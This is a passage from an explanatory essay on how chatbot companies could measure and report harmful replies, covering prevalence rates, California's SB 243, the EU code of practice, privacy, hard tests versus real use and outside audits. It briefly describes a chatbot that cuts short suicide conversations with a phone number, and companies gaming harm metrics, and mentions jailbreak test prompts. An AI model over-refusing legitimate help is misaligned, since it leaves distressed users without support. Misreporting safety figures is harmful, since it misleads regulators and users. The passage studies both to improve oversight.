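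The most useful idea to borrow from video platforms is counting what people see instead of what the company removes. A count of removed videos can rise because there are more bad videos or because the company has become better at finding them. The rate of bad videos in a random sample of views avoids this problem because the sample includes videos the company's detectors missed. Like video platforms, chatbot companies could also publish the same measure every quarter with a range.

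Labels are harder to get for chatbot replies than for videos. Thousands of people may watch the same video, so one reviewer's decision covers all of those views. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so each reply needs its own label. Whether a reply is harmful may also depend on something the user wrote weeks earlier, so the reviewer sometimes has to read the conversation before labeling it.

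Prevalence is also a rate per view, with the same weakness as a rate per turn. If 0.17% of views were of videos that break the rules, and every view carried the same independent risk, a person who watches 20 videos a day for 180 days would have a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one. The real share of such viewers who see one must be lower because some people see far more of these videos than others, but the violative view rate isn't enough to work out how much lower. Chatbot companies that copied this measure would need to report more than the rate alone.

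### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, requires yearly reports from operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service. From July 1, 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicide with users. The office will publish data from these reports.

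The number of referrals is hard to interpret. If it rises from 10,000 to 20,000, the operator may have gained users, its users may be in greater distress, or its detector may have improved. The 20,000 referrals could have gone to 20,000 people or to 1,000 people who received 20 each. The count also depends on what users write, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot's replies were safe. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to report how often those methods fail.

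An earlier version of the bill also required operators to count how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide and to undergo regular independent audits, but legislators dropped both requirements. The final law limits the report to the listed items and forbids personal information, so an operator can't include its number of users. The operator could publish that number elsewhere, along with the number of different people who received a referral. Readers could then calculate the share of users who received a referral, but not the share who were harmed.

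The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety covers the most advanced models and mainly concerns large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers who sign it assess these risks, describe them in reports to the EU's AI Office, and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to a person's health. Incident reports could show that a chatbot contributed to someone's death, but only if somebody notices the connection. They also don't show how many people faced the same risk without coming to harm.

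Neither SB 243 nor the EU code calls for a per-user rate. But the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, is a precedent for one row of the specimen. It requires companies that moderate content automatically to publish indicators of how accurate their systems are and how often they may be wrong.

### The cost to privacy

To count affected users, a company has to link each person's conversations, and a year of someone's messages can identify them even without a name. Mitchell and colleagues list privacy and surveillance among the drawbacks of long trials in which researchers log people's conversations.

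Some products already link a user's conversations to protect them. OpenAI's safety summaries do this, and ChatGPT's alerts to parents depend on knowing which account sent a message. Counting harmful replies per user can add little intrusion. A program could keep two numbers for each sampled user, the turns they took and the harmful replies they received, and delete the link to their account at the end of the year.

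The company could also add random noise to the published totals, so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person was affected. In Service B's sample, about 370 of the 20,000 users receive a harmful reply within 180 days. Changing that count by 10 people would move the published share by only 0.05 percentage points. The same noise would make a figure based on 20 users unreliable, so a company may have to withhold results for very small groups.

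Reviewers still have to read the flagged replies, which are likely to come from people's most private conversations, and they need more than one message to judge a harm that builds up slowly. Users should be able to refuse this review. If a tenth of Service B's users refused and their risk was twice everyone else's, the true 180-day share would be 2.0% instead of 1.8%. That error is small enough to accept for the sake of consent, though it would grow if refusals were more common among people in distress.

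### Hard tests show progress sooner

OpenAI argues that difficult tests measure progress more precisely than real traffic, where the relevant conversations are very rare. If a model fails in 8% of 1,000 difficult conversations, halving its failure rate removes about 40 failures, which is easy to detect. In ordinary use, where the same improvement lowers the rate from 1 to 0.5 per 100,000 turns, a company would need about 5 million independent turns with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

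However, a model may improve by a different amount on a hard test than in real use. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it published estimates of both. The table shows the fall in replies that did not fully meet the company's standards. The middle column is calculated from OpenAI's automated test scores. On mental health, for example, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%.

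| Subject | Fall on the hard test | Fall in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | About 80% |

Failures fell in both the tests and real use in all three cases. For emotional reliance, though, 6% of the earlier failures remained in the test, compared with an estimated 20% or so in real use. OpenAI published how much the real-use failure rates fell but not the rates themselves, so readers can't tell how many people were still receiving failing replies.

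In the August 2026 card's simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that broke the policy rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant change. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in a trial with real users and planned to investigate the difference. The simulated test may have overstated the problem, or the trial may have been too small to detect it. For example, if the real rate doubled from 4 to 8 per 100,000 turns, a trial with 50,000 turns per model would be expected to show only two failures with the old model and four with the new one. Publishing the number of turns and an interval would let readers judge which explanation is more likely.

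Hard tests can also exaggerate how much a new model has improved. Developers build these tests from older models' failures, so an old model does badly partly because the test targets its weaknesses. OpenAI makes this point about GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak test, whose prompts came from programs instructed to break earlier GPT models. Companies should keep using such tests during development, when quick results matter most, and report rates from real use after release. Publishing a replay forecast beside the later measurement would show whether the company can predict its own failures.

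### Changing definitions and gaming the figures

A rate can change because the measurement changed. The card for GPT-5.5 Instant reports that 92.4% of GPT-5.3 Instant's messages in simulated self-harm conversations followed OpenAI's policy. The August card, three updates later, reports 81.6% for the same model on a test with the same name. Between the two cards, GPT-5.3's failure rate more than doubled, and it went from slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 to slightly behind it. OpenAI cautions that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time and a card may test a later version of an older model.

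A company under pressure could exploit this freedom by narrowing its definition of harm or raising the judge's threshold for flagging a reply. It could also change the denominator. If the chatbot began sending a harmless greeting every time someone opened the app, and the company counted each greeting as a turn, the per-turn rate would fall although nobody was safer. The greetings wouldn't change the share of users affected, but a company could lower that too by counting people who barely used the service. If Service B counted a second million people who had opened an account, sent one message and left, its yearly share would fall from 2.5% to about 1.2%.

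These tricks are a reason to publish several figures with fixed rules. The deployer should define a user, a turn and a harmful reply, and report results separately for light and heavy users. When it changes its judge or a definition, it can run the old and new versions side by side for one period to show readers how much of the change in the figures comes from the measurement. It could also finalize the judge's instructions before each yearly report, as Williams and colleagues did for their forecasts. It also helps to publish corrections, as OpenAI did in the change log of GPT-6 Astra's card when it revised some health scores after finding that it had set up the tests wrongly.

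A harder problem is that a company can actually lower the rate in a way that leaves people worse off. A chatbot that answered every mention of suicide with a telephone number and then ended the conversation would give few harmful replies but little help. The report should therefore include how often the chatbot refuses or cuts short a legitimate conversation. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra already plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and the company could apply the same measure to real use.

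### Averages for comparing models

The share of users affected depends on the users as well as the chatbot. A coding assistant will nearly always have a lower share than a companion app, even if both run on the same model. Someone choosing between two models would learn more from their average rates on the same set of conversations.

For that purpose the average is the right figure, and a company can obtain it by replaying the same conversations with both models. A parent or a regulator, however, wants to know how many people a particular service harms, which depends partly on its mix of users.

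Companies that need to compare services can use standardisation, which epidemiologists use to compare death rates between towns with older and younger populations. Here is an invented example with two services.

| | Service C | Service D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users in distress | 10% | 1% |
| Distressed users affected | 20% | 30% |
| Other users affected | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| All users affected | 2.9% | 1.8% |
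| All users affected if 5% were in distress | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Service D harms a smaller share of its users only because few of them are in distress. It harms a larger share of each group, so it would also harm a larger share overall if both services had the same mix of users. Anyone can do this calculation from the results for each group, which is another reason to publish them.

### What an outside auditor would need

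Without a company's cooperation, auditors can test its product but can't measure how often it harms people. In *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of the teenage version. The chatbot consistently refused explicit sexual role-play. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, the parent received no alert. If the test conditions were right, even 13 accounts without an alert are enough to conclude that such accounts trigger an alert less than about 21% of the time.

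OpenAI disputes the test conditions. It told Reuters that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that most of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. According to Geo News, Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects produced notifications. An auditor with access to the system's records could check when each link became active. Auditors probably also need accounts with a history, because the system may treat a new account differently from one that a teenager has used for months.

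Outsiders can also study whole conversation histories that users agree to share. Allan Brooks let Adler study his million words of conversation, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid volunteers for their complete histories. But volunteers differ from other users, and someone still in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to volunteer.

An auditor checking a published share of users affected would need the conversation histories of a random sample of users, with names replaced by codes. The auditor should draw the sample, since the company could leave out the worst cases. The company would also have to disclose which conversations it had excluded, such as temporary chats, and how many.

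The sample needn't be large to catch a serious understatement. If Service B claimed that 1.8% of its users are affected within 180 days and the claim were true, an auditor who examined 300 histories would expect to find five or six affected users, and would find 12 or more only about 1% of the time. If the true share were 5.3%, the auditor would find 12 or more over 80% of the time. The company's judge would raise about 160 false flags across the 1.6 million turns in those histories.

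The auditor can't rely on that judge alone, because a judge that misses a kind of harm would miss it again in the audit. The auditor can check for this by planting known harmful replies among the turns the judge screens. If the judge caught 90% of 200 planted replies, the auditor would know its sensitivity to within about four percentage points. The planted replies should come from outside the company, which may have tuned its judge on its own examples, and should include harms that build up gradually. The auditor should also run a second judge from another developer over the same histories and have people read the replies the two judges disagree on.
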